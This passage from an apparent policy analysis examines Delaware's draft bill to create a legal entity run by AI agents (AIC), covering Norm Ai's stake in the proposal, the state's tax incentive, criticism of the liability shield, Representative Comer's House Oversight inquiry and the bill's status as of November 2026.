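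The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) warns that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez both have a stake in their proposal. Nay's company, Norm Ai, sells compliance software to businesses, and AICs would have many rules to comply with. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's article (2026) first appeared on 13 July as *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. By the next day, *Fortune* had a new headline that left out the company's name, although the text still described Norm Ai as leading the partnership.

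In the state's favour, both versions disclosed who the writers were and invited other companies to help develop the framework. The draft gives Norm Ai no special role, and Spotlight Delaware found it unclear whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. But the draft does not require committee members to withdraw from decisions that affect their own businesses, and two of them must have experience developing or using AI. The state's general ethics rules may cover some conflicts, but an explicit rule would be better because no court can review the committee's admission decisions.

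The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit". A sandbox with fifty companies would raise only $50,000 a year from the annual tax. If the state removed the committee and 100,000 AICs registered, the tax would raise $100 million. Delaware would earn far more by ending the careful examination of companies than by keeping it, the same incentive that led New Jersey to loosen its corporation law.

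Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Zeberkiewicz says the shield works "like any limited liability company". The comparison is partly fair, and an AIC's owner would face a capital requirement that an LLC's owner does not. But an LLC's managers are usually people whom a victim can also sue. An AIC replaces them with software that has no money of its own, so the same shield leaves the victim with fewer people to sue.

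The most serious political challenge came on 26 October 2026, when James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer. Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an inquiry into "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency" in the plan. TechSpot reports that he is concerned the plan could shield owners and investors from liability for harm. Supporters reply that a legal identity gives victims someone to sue. This addresses the complaint about responsibility better than the one about money, as the vaccine maker's $1.62 million loss illustrates. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

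The bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly, according to Quinn. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house will have to vote for it for it to pass.
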